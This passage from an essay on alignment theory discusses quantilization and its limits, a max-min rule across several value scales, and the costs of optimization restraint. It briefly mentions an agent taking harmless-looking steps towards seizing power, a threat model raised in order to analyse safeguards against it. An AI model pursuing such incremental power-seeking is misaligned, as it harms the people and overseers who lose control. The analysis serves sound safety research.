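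The protection weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If a quantilizer chooses separately from the best tenth on ten occasions, it can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as before. That matters if the damage comes from the whole sequence, such as a series of harmless-looking steps towards seizing power. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to a standard model of repeated decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently. Its guarantee still depends on assumptions about how the damage arises.

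*When to use quantilization* identifies another limit. Taylor's result assumes that the value scale may overlook costs but not benefits. If the official's usual plans also bring large unnoticed benefits, such as keeping two countries at peace, ranking the plans could discard the ones that produce those benefits. When unseen costs and unseen benefits can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution keeps a guarantee. According to the post, this is realistic for fully general tasks, whose effects could spread across the reachable universe. Imitation might let an AI system do people's work faster, but it wouldn't improve the decisions.

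A trusted distribution is hard to find for the extreme cases at issue here. Officials have chosen many budgets, but nobody has experience choosing what to do with a galaxy. Drawing from the best 1% of all possible arrangements of its atoms would not be a safeguard, because nearly everything in that 1% could still be worthless.

### Protecting the lowest score

A reader of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* proposed a different kind of caution, in which an agent takes several value scales, adjusts them to roughly agree on ordinary cases, and chooses the option whose lowest expected score across the scales is highest. If the present world has the same score on every scale and remains an option, the chosen option can't have a lower expected score than the present on any scale.

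In the earlier example, Red and Green had 100 units to divide between life ratings, which Red weighted at 60%, and positive emotion, which Green weighted at 60%. Red's favourite division gave Red a score of 60 and Green a score of 40. An even division gives both of them 50, which is the highest minimum score of any division and five-sixths of the best score each could have had.

Rescaling the scores changes the result. Doubling all of Green's scores doesn't alter her preferences, but it makes Red's score the lower one in every possible division. The rule then puts all 100 units into life ratings, as Red wants.

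Matching the scales on ordinary cases prevents such an arbitrary doubling, but the agent still needs to know which cases to match, because in this example that choice determines the compromise. The even division results from giving Red and Green the same score for a country with equal amounts of both goods. If the agent instead matches their scores for a country with 60% life ratings and 40% emotion, the rule recommends a 60–40 division. Matching them for a country with 40% life ratings and 60% emotion produces a 40–60 division.

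Ord's analysis of moral trade avoids this difficulty because each party only has to judge whether a deal improves on what would happen without it, not whether one unit on Victoria's scale equals one on Paul's. But what happens without a deal depends on who already has power, whereas the lowest-score rule could protect someone who has none.

The rule can also give a lot of influence to whichever scale is hardest to raise. Suppose one scale can't go above twice the present world's score, while another rises with every galaxy people use well. Once the first has reached its limit and the second has passed that level, further gains on the second don't raise the lowest score. The agent would then have no reason to prefer billions of flourishing galaxies to empty ones, unless it had a rule for breaking ties.

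### What restraint costs

From A's point of view, a less optimized world is a worse one, which is why Carlsmith asks how less optimization could ever be desirable. The loss is greatest for people with linear values, who would consider almost everything lost if caution confined humanity to one galaxy out of twenty billion.

Stopping optimization early can sacrifice much less than it protects. In the earlier example with comfort, friendship and freedom, A ignores freedom and B considers all three essential. If A stops at (4, 4, 1), before taking the last unit of freedom, A gets 79% of the best possible score and B gets 59%. If A continued, A's score would rise to 100% and B's would fall to zero. Many people also say their ideal is well below the maximum, so they may not regard stopping early as a sacrifice.

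Another reader of Alexander's essay suggested that an AI system could protect a world from outside interference without optimizing it towards any goal. People inside could go on disagreeing. The reader acknowledged that this wouldn't solve any of their problems and that nobody knows how to build such a system.

An agent that holds back may also lose to one that doesn't. Carlsmith has discussed whether good values would survive competition among powerful agents, including "locusts" that care only about consuming resources. One reader guessed that defence was about 80% likely to have the advantage over attack in space, and so estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. If attack has the advantage, cautious agents would have to prevent locusts from arising or stop them early, which could take a great deal of power.
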